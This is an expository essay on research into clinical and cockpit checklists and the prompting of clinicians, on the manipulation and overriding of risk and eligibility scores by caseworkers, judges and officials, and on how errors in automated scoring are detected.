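A second person or a machine can help with a checklist without filling it in, by listening while others work and asking about any item they skip. Hospital researchers call this prompting. Hospitals often introduce a checklist along with some way of making staff use it, so it is hard to tell how much of any improvement comes from the list itself.

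### Six questions on the morning round

In the summer of 2009, Weiss, Moazed and colleagues tested a daily checklist with and without prompting in an intensive care unit at Northwestern Memorial Hospital in Chicago. *Prompting Physicians to Address a Daily Checklist and Process of Care* compares the unit's two teams of doctors, who admitted patients on alternate days. Both teams had the same checklist, which the unit had introduced that March. Nurses, pharmacists and doctors each filled in part of it, and a senior doctor had to initial it.

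For 82 days, one team also had a prompter, a junior doctor with no patients to look after, who joined the morning round. If the team discussed a patient without mentioning one of six items, the prompter asked a scripted question about that item. For a catheter in a large vein, the prompter said how many days it had been there and asked whether the doctors wanted to keep it.

The prompter attended about two-thirds of the rounds and had to ask at least one question on 64.7% of patient-days (one patient's stay for one day). So on most patient-days, doctors who had the list available still overlooked something on it.

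Of the 140 patients in the prompted team's care, 14 died in hospital (10.0%), compared with 26 of the other team's 125 (20.8%). The other team's death rate was close to the unit's rates before the checklist existed, which were 24.0% in the same season a year earlier and 20.2% in the rest of that year.

It would be remarkable if six questions halved the number of deaths, and the study is too small to establish that they did. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, the odds of dying with prompting were 0.34 times the odds without it (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.76). Of the unprompted team's patients, 26 died and 99 survived, a death rate of 21%. Applying the two ends of the interval to those patients' odds of dying gives death rates of about 4% and 17%. Prompting could therefore prevent as many as four-fifths of the deaths or as few as one-fifth.

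The study took place in a single unit, and the researchers did not randomise the patients. They randomly chose which of two teams would get the prompter, but randomising only two teams cannot even out differences between the doctors. They also sent no observer to the other team, so they could not say how it used its checklist.

In a follow-up, Weiss, Persell and colleagues (2012), in *Empiric antibiotic, mechanical ventilation, and central venous catheter duration as potential factors*, tried to find out which change in treatment had saved lives. The best candidate was a shorter course of empirical antibiotics, which doctors give when no laboratory culture has confirmed an infection. Among the patients who received them, the odds ratio for death with prompting was 0.41. When the researchers also took account of how long each patient had the drugs, it rose to 0.50. The share of the benefit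 that shorter courses explain is therefore

(0.50 − 0.41) / (1 − 0.41) ≈ 0.15

or about 15%. Weiss and colleagues suggest that many small improvements may account for the rest. Chance, or a difference between the teams, could account for some of it too.

Given the results for the six items, it looks more likely that the teams differ. The first four rows give medians, and the last two give averages.

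| Item | Patient-days on which the prompter had to ask | With prompting | Without prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urinary catheter | 41.2% | In place for 3 days | 4 days |
| Empirical antibiotics | 36.3% | Given for 2 days | 3 days |
| Catheter in a large vein | 25.7% | In place for 3 days | 5 days |
| Coming off the ventilator | 14.1% | 22 days without a ventilator | 16 days |
| Drugs to prevent blood clots | 1.5% | Given on 96% of eligible days | 76% |
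| Drugs to prevent stomach ulcers | 1.0% | Given on 93% of eligible days | 83% |

The prompter asked most often about urinary catheters, the only item without a statistically significant improvement. The gap for clot prevention was 20 percentage points, yet the prompter had to ask about it on only 5 of 336 patient-days. Even if each question led to several days of treatment, they could explain only a small part of the gap.

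Weiss and colleagues think that one question can change what doctors do for other patients and on later days. Doctors who know that someone is listening may also go through the items without waiting for the question, in which case the benefit comes partly from expecting to be asked. But the study cannot rule out that the prompted team was already better at preventing clots when the study began.

### An electronic list that interrupted nobody

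Few hospitals can spare a doctor to ask questions on rounds, so in 2011 the same unit compared a human prompter with an electronic checklist in the patient record. *A Clinical Trial Comparing Physician Prompting With an Unprompted Automated Electronic Checklist* (Weiss, Dibardino and colleagues, 2013) covered only empirical antibiotics, in 296 patients who had received them for at least a day.

Patients on the prompted team received these antibiotics on 63.1% of patient-days, compared with 70.0% for the team with the electronic list, or about one day fewer for every 14 days of care. The median course was three days in both groups. In the prompted group, 17.5% of patients died in hospital, compared with 24.0% in the electronic list group, but the difference was not significant.

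Weiss and colleagues also report that prompting made doctors more than four times as likely to stop the antibiotics or switch to a narrower one. Wiki Journal Club's *Prompting vs Checklist to Reduce Empiric Antibiotics* lists the counts. Doctors made such a change on 24 of the 55 patient-days when the prompter stepped in (44%), and on 16 of 166 days with the electronic list (10%). These days differ because the prompter spoke only when the team had failed to mention antibiotics. Doctors filled in the electronic list whether or not they had just discussed the drugs, so it would naturally lead to fewer changes per use. In absolute numbers, the prompted group had eight more changes than the electronic-list group, and it also had more patients.

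Wiki Journal Club objects that the two interventions were unequal. The researchers showed the senior doctors once where to find the electronic list and never reminded them to use it. The question about antibiotics was in the middle of a longer form, and nothing happened if a doctor left it blank. The 166 days are apparently those when doctors answered it. Since the group's patients spent more than 600 days in the unit, doctors seem to have left the question blank most of the time.

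The objection is right, and it limits what we can conclude about machines from the study. A person interrupted one team, while the other team had a form that did not interrupt them. A fair comparison would put the same question to the same doctors at the same point in the round, once from a person and once on a screen. The 2013 study does support the 2009 finding that doctors often ignore a list, on paper or on a computer, if nobody asks about it.

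However, the electronic-list group used about as much empirical antibiotic as the prompted group had two years earlier. Weiss and colleagues suggest that the first study permanently changed the unit's habits. If so, a unit may need a prompter only for a while.

### Prompting in 59 intensive care units

The largest test of prompting was CHECKLIST-ICU, a Brazilian trial published in 2016, which Critical Care Reviews describes in detail. Researchers randomly assigned 118 intensive care units, with 6,761 patients, to a new routine or to their usual care. In the 59 units with the new routine, a nurse read an 11-item checklist aloud on each weekday round, the team answered, and someone wrote down goals for the day. In the afternoon, a nurse contacted the doctor on call about anything still undone.

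The units followed the routine on about nine weekdays in ten, but it did not reduce deaths. In the checklist units, 32.9% of patients died in hospital within 60 days, compared with 34.8% under usual care. Those patients had been slightly less ill on admission, and after adjustment the odds ratio was 1.02 (confidence interval 0.82 to 1.26).

The smallest effect in the Chicago interval, an odds ratio of 0.76, is larger than any effect in the Brazilian interval. Unless prompting worked very differently in the two places, the Chicago study probably overestimated the effect of prompting on deaths.

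The Brazilian nurses read out every item, including those the team had already dealt with, while the Chicago prompter mentioned only those the team had overlooked. The Brazilian routine also ran for six months at most. These differences might matter, but the Brazilian teams did have someone asking about the items.

The routine did change treatment. Patients had a urinary catheter on 62.8% of days instead of 74.8%, and those on ventilators were more likely to get the smaller breaths that protect the lungs. Staff also rated teamwork more highly. Clot prevention hardly differed (74.8% and 75.0%), so the 20-point gap in Chicago looks even less like an effect of asking. Although urinary catheters were used less, the infection rate among patients who still had one was no lower.

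CHECKLIST-ICU cannot separate the effect of the list from the effect of someone asking about it, because the usual-care units had neither and also held rounds less often. It does show that a list and persistent questions together can make staff do more of what the list recommends without measurably reducing deaths.

### Surgery before and after the checklist

Surgical checklists have had similarly mixed results. In 2009, Alex Haynes and colleagues published the first large study of the World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist and found that deaths and complications fell after eight hospitals around the world began to use it. In 2014, David Urbach and colleagues compared hospitals across Ontario before and after they adopted surgical checklists and found no significant fall in deaths or complications.

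In both the 2009 study and an American project that reduced infections from catheters, somebody had the authority to hold up the work. Weiss and colleagues point out that surgeons in the 2009 study could not begin an operation, or send the patient to the recovery room, until the team had completed the checklist. In the catheter project, they write, nurses could stop a doctor who was inserting a catheter incorrectly, and hospital managers openly supported the nurses.

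Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in nearly every operation, but those reports do not show whether surgical teams stopped and answered the questions. Poor use may explain the null result. Another possible explanation is that patients in Ontario were already less likely to die after surgery than those in the 2009 study, so there was less room for improvement. Both studies compared hospitals before and after a change, and neither varied enforcement separately, so they cannot settle which explanation is right.

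### Ticking yes for work not done

A completed checklist can be badly wrong. *The antibiotic checklist* (van Daalen, Hulscher and colleagues, 2018) compared doctors' answers on a checklist in nine Dutch hospitals with the patients' records. The checklist had seven items, such as taking two sets of blood cultures before starting treatment. The doctors knew that the researchers would measure the checklist's effect, but not that anyone would compare their answers with the records.

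Of 7,881 answers, 20.7% were a yes for something the records showed had not happened, and 3.3% were a no for something the doctor had done. The 20.7% understates how unreliable a yes was, because many correct answers were a no. Doctors answered yes 5,020 times, and 1,628 of those answers (32%) did not match the records. More than half of the yes answers about following the local guideline on which antibiotic to use were wrong (540 of 1,023).

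Not all of these were careless or dishonest. In nearly four in ten cases, the item did not apply to the patient, for example because the dose needed no adjustment. Many of the others were near misses. When doctors wrongly ticked the item on blood cultures, they had usually taken one set instead of two. Some doctors who ticked that they had switched a patient from a drip to tablets within 72 hours had made the switch on the fourth or fifth day.

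Patients whose doctors had actually done five or more of the items went home after about five days, compared with about ten days for those whose doctors had done at most one. Using the checklist was not by itself associated with a shorter stay. van Daalen and colleagues plausibly conclude that doing the work matters, rather than filling in the form. But patients who recover quickly are easier to switch to tablets, so some of the difference may come from the illness, even though the researchers adjusted for age, diagnosis and other conditions.

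A doctor can fill in a form alone, but in an airliner one pilot reads each item aloud and the other has to answer, so someone always asks. Yet on the 60 flights mentioned in the discussion of cockpit automation, pilots answered 43 times without properly looking. *Designing a Better Error Trap* (Berman and Dismukes, 2010) describes a captain who replied that the doors were closed while looking down into a flight bag. The first officer noticed that a cargo door was open. Another captain looked at a switch that was off and said it was on.

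These lapses were rare compared with the number of items. In Dismukes and Berman (2010), in *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit*, the full report on the same flights, the estimated error rate is well under 1% of opportunities. But crews caught only about 14% of the mistakes they made with checklists. (There was one observer per flight, who judged where pilots were looking from the direction of their heads, so both figures are rough.)

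The kind of question asked may explain the difference between the cockpit and the Chicago ward. A pilot hears the same words before every flight and almost always gives the same answer, so it is easy to answer from habit. The prompter in Chicago asked only when the doctors had missed something, mentioned a fact about that patient, and wanted a decision. Berman and Dismukes recommend pointing at each switch while answering, a habit they saw in one pilot. This slows the pilot down and draws both pilots' eyes to the switch.

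Rank matters too. When the captain was flying, first officers caught 12.1% of the captain's deviations from procedure, while captains caught 27.9% of first officers' deviations. Some first officers may have noticed a mistake and kept quiet. Rank would not stop a machine from correcting a captain, although the captain might find the machine easier to ignore.

### Can a machine do the asking?

*Prompting with electronic checklist improves clinician performance in medical emergencies* (Sevilla-Berrios, O'Horo and colleagues, 2018) tested prompting by a person, although it is sometimes cited as evidence for electronic prompting. In this Mayo Clinic simulation, 18 clinicians treated a mannequin with a life-threatening illness, first in their usual way and then, at least two weeks later, with a team member who read out steps from an electronic checklist. The share of critical tasks they left out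 fell from 46% to 32%, and the number who asked about allergies rose from 8 to 16.

Before the second test, the clinicians had a lesson and practised on two or three other cases. No group took the test twice without the checklist, so practice may explain some of the improvement. Only a third of the clinicians found the software easy to use, which suggests that part of the help came from having someone else operate it.

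In one direct comparison, reminders sent by computer worked better than reminders given in person. *The effectiveness of intravenous (IV) to oral (PO) antibiotic switch (IVOS) interventions* (Obed-Arthur, Lim and Dunsmure, 2026) reviews 58 studies of ways to move pneumonia patients from a drip to tablets. In a Chinese study from 2021, pharmacists first told doctors in person when a patient could switch, and later sent the reminder through the computer. Patients spent less time on a drip and in hospital in the second period. Other things may have changed between the two periods, and a pharmacist still decided when to send the reminder. But the result suggests that doctors will act on an on-screen message if it concerns a particular patient and arrives when there is something to do.

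To replace the Chicago prompter, a machine would also have to notice what the doctors had failed to discuss. *Checklist Prompters Support ICU Rounds*, from the American Association of Critical-Care Nurses, reports that a single trained observer is enough to judge reliably whether a team has covered each item. King, Angus and colleagues (2023) tried to automate this in *A voice-based digital assistant for intelligent prompting of evidence-based practices*. Their program transcribed recordings of 106 discussions on intensive care rounds, identified which recommended treatments applied to the patient, and listed those the team had not addressed. They compared its list with the prompts that experienced nurses had written while watching the same rounds.

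The program found 68% of the items the nurses would have raised, and the nurses agreed with 45% of its prompts. For a paper checklist with 100 items for a group of patients, the study's averages imply that the nurses would raise about 29 items and the program about 44, with 20 in common.

| Who asks | Questions asked | Needed, according to the nurses | Not needed | Needed but not asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
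| Someone reading out the whole list | 100 | 29 | 71 | 0 |
| The program | 44 | 20 | 24 | 9 |

The program would skip about two-thirds of the unnecessary questions, but also nearly a third of the necessary ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how soon people stop paying attention to the questions. If doctors answer the hundredth question as automatically as the captain with the flight bag, asking fewer questions may catch more problems. King and colleagues could not test this because they ran the program on recordings, so no doctor heard its prompts.

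Language models have since made it easier to match a conversation to a list. *Exploring Ambient Artificial Intelligence to Enhance Learning and Feedback* (2026) describes an assistant that transcribes the conversation when staff hand over a patient from the operating theatre to intensive care. It sorts what they say under the items of the hospital's handover checklist and highlights any item nobody discussed. The developers built it for training sessions with simulated patients, where the highlighted items can show teachers and learners what they left out.

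Detecting an omission is probably easier than getting a doctor to respond to it. *Daily Prompting on ICU Checklist Use Improves Patient Outcomes*, a commentary on the first Chicago study, asks whether senior doctors would accept questions as readily from a nurse, a pharmacist or a computer as they did from another doctor. The Brazilian trial suggests that nurses can do the prompting, at least where the hospital has made it part of their work. It is less clear whether computers can, because a doctor can close a window on a screen without the awkward silence that follows ignoring a colleague's question in front of the team.

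Software could prevent the doctor from continuing without an answer, much as the 2009 surgical teams could not start without completing their list. But the Dutch results show that a compulsory yes may be unreliable. It would be better for the software to check the patient's record first. Van Daalen and colleagues found the false ticks by applying fixed rules to data from the patients' files, and a computer could apply many of the same rules while the doctor is still prescribing. It could then show that the laboratory has received only one set of blood cultures and ask whether a second is needed, rather than ask whether the doctor has taken any. The doctor should still be free to say no, since there is sometimes a good reason. In 84 cases, the Dutch doctors had openly answered no because they thought blood cultures were unnecessary for that diagnosis.

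## What happens to discretion when scoring is automated?

People who disagree with a score can override it by leaving it unchanged and openly deciding against it. They can also make a hidden adjustment by changing the answers to individual items until they get the total they want. An override normally leaves a record, often with a reason, whereas after a hidden adjustment the form looks ordinary and the score seems to support the decision.

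Anyone who rates the items and knows the cut-off can quietly adjust the ratings to change the result, or openly override it. Hidden adjustment becomes much harder when a computer takes the ratings from existing records, because nobody fills in the answers by hand. People can still override the result if the rules allow it.

### Changing the answers

In the 1990s, Colombia began using a poverty score to decide who could get subsidised health insurance. Municipal staff interviewed families about their housing, schooling, work and income, and a computer program from the central government turned the answers into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. Families in towns and cities qualified with a score of 47 or less. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2010) examined the records of about 18 million people interviewed between 1994 and 2003. Sometime after July 1997, the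 government explained the formula to municipal officials. From 1998, far fewer people scored just above 47 than just below it. Household surveys that did not affect benefits showed no such drop.

Camacho and Conover also recalculated the scores from the recorded answers. Most of them matched, and the recalculated scores had the same drop after 47, so whoever was cheating had mostly changed the answers and let the program calculate the score. In one municipality, about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods were recorded as interviewed on a single day, all with a score of 31 and the same answers on schooling, earnings and possessions. Those records cannot be real. Across the country, Camacho and Conover identified about 415,000 people with suspiciously similar answers, and 97% of them scored below 47. Some of the others may be real, since poor families in similar housing can give similar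 answers.

The drop was larger where mayoral elections were closer, which suggests that local politicians were using the score to win votes. The program added correctly, but this did not prevent cheating because the municipalities controlled the answers entered into it. To prevent this kind of cheating, the answers have to come from records that people who want a particular result cannot edit.

People also adjust answers because they think the score is unfair. For *All Unhappy Families*, Bosk (2015) interviewed 35 child-protection workers in an American state that uses a risk form after workers confirm abuse or neglect. A high score puts the parent on a register that bars them from jobs involving children, and the top risk level requires workers to immediately ask a court to remove the children. Workers could raise a family's risk level with a supervisor's approval, but they could not lower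 it.

One worker told Bosk about going back through the form and deciding that something was "not that big of a problem" after all. The same worker also moved cases into more serious categories. Others felt bound by the result, including one who said, "We don't make the decision, the computer does." The interviews show that hidden adjustment happens, but they don't measure how often.

A worker who thinks a score is too high but cannot openly lower it has a reason to change an answer. *What Counts?* (Bosk, 2016) proposes letting workers ask to lower a risk level as well as raise it, with a committee of experts reviewing the requests. *The goldilocks problem* (Bosk and Feely, 2020) compares two states that use the same kind of form and attributes differences in its use to the form's design and the states' policies, not to individual workers. This gives some reason to expect that a different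 override rule would change what workers do.

### Scoring for the side that pays

A rater can also shift a score without meaning to. Daniel Murrie and colleagues tested this in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013). They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the files of sex offenders whom a state was supposedly considering for long-term confinement. All the experts scored the same files, but some thought they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence.

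Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that it took only a meeting of about 15 minutes to create this belief, in which a retired lawyer talked to the experts about the case from one side's point of view. On the PCL-R, a psychopathy checklist on which a score of 30 usually marks someone as dangerous, the prosecution's experts scored the three main offenders about three points higher on average than the defence's experts did. When the researchers paired each prosecution expert with each defence expert, the prosecution's score was more than six points higher in 29% of pairs. Ordinary disagreement between raters would produce a gap that large in that direction in fewer than 3% of pairs.

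The largest effect in the experiment was 0.85 standard deviations. If both groups' scores follow a bell curve with the same spread, the chance that a randomly chosen prosecution expert gives a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert is

Φ(0.85 / √2) ≈ 0.73

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. Without any bias, it would be 0.50.

The researchers decided which side each expert worked for, so lawyers could not have caused this gap by picking sympathetic experts. In real cases, lawyers' choice of experts may widen it. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, surveyed 206 forensic psychologists and found that the more strongly they opposed the death penalty, the more willing they were to work for the defence in capital cases.

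The experts also scored the Static-99, an earlier version of the scale that researchers in New South Wales tried to automate. The bias was much smaller on this scale, which leaves less to judgement, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime*. A computer that reads a man's convictions from a database would give him the same points whichever side had asked. Some discretion would remain, because someone has to explain what the score means. According to *Static-99R Reporting Practices in Sexually Violent Predator Cases*, defence experts preferred to quote reoffending rates over five years and from routine samples, while prosecution experts preferred ten-year rates and high-risk samples, though both can describe the same score accurately.

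Automating a scale later does not remove adjustments that people have already made. In *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker*, caseworkers' risk ratings did not match their own notes about the same families. The paper warns that agencies often feed such ratings into newer algorithms, which then reproduce any bias in the ratings while appearing more neutral.

### The broken leg

Once a computer supplies the ratings, a person who has information the formula doesn't include has to override it openly. Paul Meehl discussed when this is right in a 1957 paper, using the example of a formula that gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. If someone then learns that the professor has just broken a leg, anyone sensible would override the formula.

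A broken leg is easy to confirm, almost settles the question, and is too rare for the formula's designers to have had enough cases to include it. But most of the things that make a professional want to override a score are impressions, facts weakly linked to the outcome, or facts the formula has already counted.

The odds show how strong the extra fact needs to be. A 90% chance means odds of 9 to 1 that the professor will go. New information changes the odds like this:

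new odds = old odds × (how common the fact is among people who go / how common it is among people who stay at home)

If the odds are 9 to 1 that the professor will go, a new fact makes staying at home more likely than going only if it is more than nine times as common among people who stay at home. A broken leg easily meets that threshold. If the professor instead looked tired at lunch, and this is twice as common among people who stay at home, the odds fall to 4.5 to 1. That is still an 82% chance of going, so the override would usually be wrong.

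If the formula had given only a 60% chance, the odds would have started at 1.5 to 1, and looking tired would have been enough to reverse the forecast. Overriding a confident forecast therefore takes much stronger evidence than overriding a doubtful one. (The calculation treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad and assumes that the formula has not already taken the professor's tiredness into account.)

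Meehl's argument justifies overriding a score only in rare cases. If people could reliably recognise those cases, their overrides would be more accurate than the scores they replaced.

### How real overrides turn out

The results for correctional risk scales are hard to interpret. *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) examines people released on parole in the US state of Georgia between 2013 and 2015. An algorithm scored each person from 1 to 10 and recommended one of three levels of supervision, which the parole officer could raise or lower. Officers departed from the recommendation in about a quarter of 8,352 cases near the boundaries between levels.

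| Officer's decision | People | Earlier felony arrests (average) | Earlier arrests for violence (average) | Arrested again within three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the algorithm | 6,157 | 5.61 | 0.92 | 62% |
| Stricter supervision | 1,254 | 5.08 | 1.32 | 55% |
| More lenient supervision | 941 | 6.24 | 0.98 | 63% |

Assamidanov and Powell conclude that stricter overrides reduced reoffending and that lenient ones had no significant effect. Their analysis relies on what they describe as the random assignment of officers to parolees. (Powell worked for the Georgia department that supervises parolees.) They take the first result as a sign that officers can spot things the algorithm misses, but closer supervision might reduce reoffending among anyone who gets it. To show that the officers chose well, researchers would have to compare the parolees they chose with parolees picked at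 random for the same extra supervision.

The table suggests another explanation for the stricter overrides. The people who received them had fewer felony arrests than average but more arrests for violence, and the algorithm already used both facts. Officers may have cared more about how serious a new offence might be than about how likely a new arrest was. That concern is reasonable, but it reflects a disagreement about what the score should measure and does not make the officers better forecasters. The lenient overrides may have saved staff time with little harm, since the people who received them were rearrested at about the same rate as those whose officers followed the algorithm.

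Evidence from hiring is less favourable to discretion. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service workers but left the final choice to managers. Among managers with similar applicants, those who seemed to go against the test's recommendations more often made worse hires on average. According to NBER's *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring* (2016), the test scores predicted who would stay longer better than the managers did. Length of stay is not all that matters in an employee, and some exceptions may have been good ones. But if managers had mostly been acting on useful private knowledge, those who made more exceptions should have made better hires.

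### Sixty-two bail judges

The most detailed study of overrides is about bail. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) analysed 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large city on the American east coast. For each defendant, an algorithm estimated the risk of missing court or of a new arrest before trial, and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 18% of the recommendations overall, including 54% of those to detain and 12% of those to release.

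A judge might override the algorithm just because of a general preference for releasing more people, or fewer. To separate this preference from skill, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 83 of every 100 defendants, the comparison was with a rule that released the 83 with the lowest risk scores. Then

effect of the judge's discretion = misconduct rate among those the judge released − misconduct rate among those the rule would have released

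A positive result means that the judge chose worse than the rule. The rule would have released some people whom the judge detained, and nobody knows what they would have done. To estimate this, Angelova and colleagues relied on the court assigning cases to judges almost at random. Some judges released nearly everyone with a low score, so their cases show roughly what happens when nobody in that group stays in jail. The researchers extended the trend across judges to a release rate of 100%. Without this extrapolation, the data would fit anything from none of the judges doing worse than the algorithm to 98% of them.

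On average, the judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15%. An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than random. The other 10%, about six judges, did better than the algorithm.

These six or so judges overrode the algorithm about as often as their colleagues did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They had similar years of experience but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The difference seems to lie in how they used information the algorithm did not have. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, and they became more likely to detain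 other, low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent offence.

Letting only the best judges override the score would be difficult, because the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify the best ones reliably, even with an average of about 600 cases each. The judges also had little chance to find a "broken leg", a decisive fact that the score misses. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes. Professionals who spend an hour with someone may have better reasons to disagree with a score.

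Even when judges are free to disagree, a recommendation can make some decisions easier to defend. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright found that recommending leniency raised the number of lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova and colleagues report that judges facing re-election became much more likely just before the vote to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, then returned to their usual practice shortly afterwards. Defendants' misconduct hardly changed, so the judges seem to have been protecting themselves more than improving their decisions.

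In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that caseworkers paid attention to extreme scores but disregarded those in the middle of the range. This may be sensible, because other evidence can most easily outweigh a middling score.

### Inspectors who knew where to look

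Discretion did much better in an experiment on industrial pollution in India. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) worked with an environmental regulator that normally chose which factories to inspect. For some factories, they doubled the inspection rate and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random. The sample was 960 industrial plants in the state of Gujarat (J-PAL, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*).

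The extra visits achieved little. According to an earlier version of *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, the regulator was more than twice as likely to inspect these factories and to cite them for breaking the rules. But it was no more likely to find the extreme polluters, whose emissions were at least five times the legal limit, and the factories became only slightly more compliant.

When the regulator chose which factories to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year, but might visit those it expected to be the dirtiest ten times a year. Duflo and colleagues used the experiment to build a model of how inspections affect pollution. In the model, the inspections the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections.

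This is strong evidence against replacing discretion with a crude rule, such as the same number of visits for every factory. It is weaker evidence against a good scoring system, because the experiment compared the regulator with a lottery, not with a formula that used the same information. Duflo and colleagues also found that the regulator knew little about how much each factory polluted, which leaves room for improvement. Still, the regulator clearly did better than random, whereas most of the bail judges' overrides did not. One likely reason is that the regulator could learn about a factory from repeated visits, while the judges had a short report on each defendant.

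### Discretion moves to the designers

Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas decided how many hours of help at home a disabled or elderly person would get each week through Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. The nurses went through a questionnaire with the person and then used their own judgement. From 2016, they still asked the questions, but an algorithm used some of the answers to put each person in a group, and the group determined the hours. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, had been getting 56 hours a week. Under the new system the state cut this to 32, although her condition had not improved.

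There was a case for the change, since two nurses could give different hours to people with the same needs. But someone still had to decide how much help was enough. The nurses had made that decision one person at a time, after meeting the person. Now the algorithm's designers and state officials made it in advance for thousands of people, when they chose which answers would count and how many hours each group would get. A nurse who thought that 32 hours was too little could no longer add any. (In 2018, a state court ordered Arkansas to stop using the system because the state had not given the public proper notice of it.)

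The child-welfare form that Bosk studied shows how much designers can decide through details that look technical. Domestic violence appears in two items, so a parent can get points for it twice. Earlier complaints add points even when investigators found nothing wrong. Several workers objected, because neighbours and former partners sometimes make false reports out of spite. Past complaints may still help to predict future abuse, but counting them raises parents' scores for reports they could not prevent.

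A rule about who may answer an item can matter as much as the item's weight. The form includes emotional harm to the child, but state policy allows only a mental health professional to confirm it. Workers rarely asked for a professional's assessment and usually marked the item as absent, so emotional harm hardly affected the score.

The cut-off is another of these choices. In the bail study, the algorithm recommended detention only for defendants with the highest of six risk scores for new criminal activity, about 16% of cases. Data can show how often people with each score get arrested again, but not how much risk justifies keeping someone in jail before trial. The designers made that judgment for every defendant when they set the cut-off, and judges could depart from it only one case at a time.

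Designers can learn from those departures if workers record them. Suppose child-protection workers could openly lower a risk level but had to give a reason. If many of them cited the double points for domestic violence, the designers would have reason to test whether the second item improved the forecasts. When workers instead change an answer to lower the score, the designers see only the lower score and have no reason to question the form.

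## Who notices when the score is wrong?

People who score by hand make many errors, but most of them are scattered. One nurse misreads a pulse band, another leaves out an item, and a colleague might have scored both patients correctly. A faulty program makes the same error whenever the same readings come up. Suppose a programmer entering the NEWS2 table types 121 instead of 111 as the lowest pulse that earns 2 points. Then, on every ward and every shift, each patient with a pulse from 111 to 120 scores a point too low.

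An error in the program is worse than a nurse's slip until someone finds it. Comparing two nurses' scores can reveal a slip, but tablets running the same program will all give the same wrong score for the same readings. A nurse's slip may also last only until the next set of observations, when someone scores the patient afresh. Once someone finds the wrong number in the program, however, changing it corrects every later score, and a hospital that has kept the readings can recalculate the earlier ones. Training may reduce nurses' errors, but no single correction will stop them making slips when they are busy.

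People can also share a bias. Nurses who score on paper, for example, tend to score too low. Comparing two nurses' scores would not reveal an error that both tend to make.

### Wrong scores on a child-welfare hotline

A fault in a program used in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers a rare chance to see what trained staff do with wrong scores. Workers on the county's hotline take calls about possible child abuse or neglect and decide whether to send an investigator. From August 2016, the program searched public records on everyone involved and estimated how likely the children were to be removed from home or reported again. It showed the worker a score from 1 to 20. If the score for removal was 18 or more, the program marked the investigation as mandatory, but a worker could override this with a supervisor's approval.

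Some of the program's live searches wrongly returned zeros, an error discovered only later. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) worked out what the scores should have been and compared them with the scores the workers saw and the decisions they made. The workers chose to investigate 66% of all the cases marked as mandatory, but only 57% of those the program had marked by mistake.

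They did even better when a score was too low. Among cases shown with a score from 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. The investigators' findings suggest these were good decisions. Of the families they visited in that range, investigators opened a case for more than half of those whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others.

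These workers paid attention to the program, so ignoring it altogether doesn't explain why they departed from its mistakes. Among cases whose correct score for removal was at least 18, they investigated 58% before the program arrived and 71% afterwards.

They had also heard the caller's account, and they could open the county's records, which held the correct facts even where the program had counted zeros. They had learned to make these decisions before there was a score, so they knew how to read the records themselves.

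The result looks very different from the laboratory findings on automation bias. The students who followed a computer's wrong instructions had accurate gauges, so access to correct information cannot fully explain the difference. But the students could respond to an instruction without looking at the gauges, whereas the hotline workers could hardly avoid the other evidence because their job was to take the call. The workers were also used to departing from the score, since even a correct one did not settle whether to investigate. De-Arteaga and colleagues add that most research on automation bias concerns diagnosing a present problem, while people are often more suspicious of forecasts about behaviour.

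The study is limited evidence that people will catch a machine's errors. Most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones. Workers who joined later have never done the job without a score, and they may rely on it more.

The workers also seem to have made better decisions in individual cases without discovering the fault that affected those cases. The program showed only the final score, not the facts behind it. De-Arteaga and colleagues think workers might have spotted the zeros if the program had shown them. They also think that showing them might have discouraged workers from opening the original records, making the errors harder to catch.

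### Two checkers who miss the same errors

An organisation that adds a second check hopes that it will catch what the first one missed. How well this works depends on whether the two checkers miss the same errors. Suppose each misses 10% of errors. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.10 × 0.10, or 1%. More generally,

share that both miss = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

where p is the share that each checker misses and ρ is the correlation between their misses. (This is the definition of correlation for two yes-or-no outcomes, rearranged.) If the correlation is 0.5, the share that both miss is

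0.10² + 0.5 × 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.01 + 0.045 = 0.055

or 5.5%. Of 1,000 errors, 55 get past both checkers instead of 10. The second checker misses only 10% of errors overall, but 55% of those that the first has already missed.

A less skilled second checker can therefore leave fewer errors uncaught if their misses are independent of the first checker's. One who misses 20% of errors leaves only 0.10 × 0.20, or 2%. Even one who misses half of all errors leaves 5%, slightly fewer than the more skilled checker whose misses correlate with the first's at 0.5.

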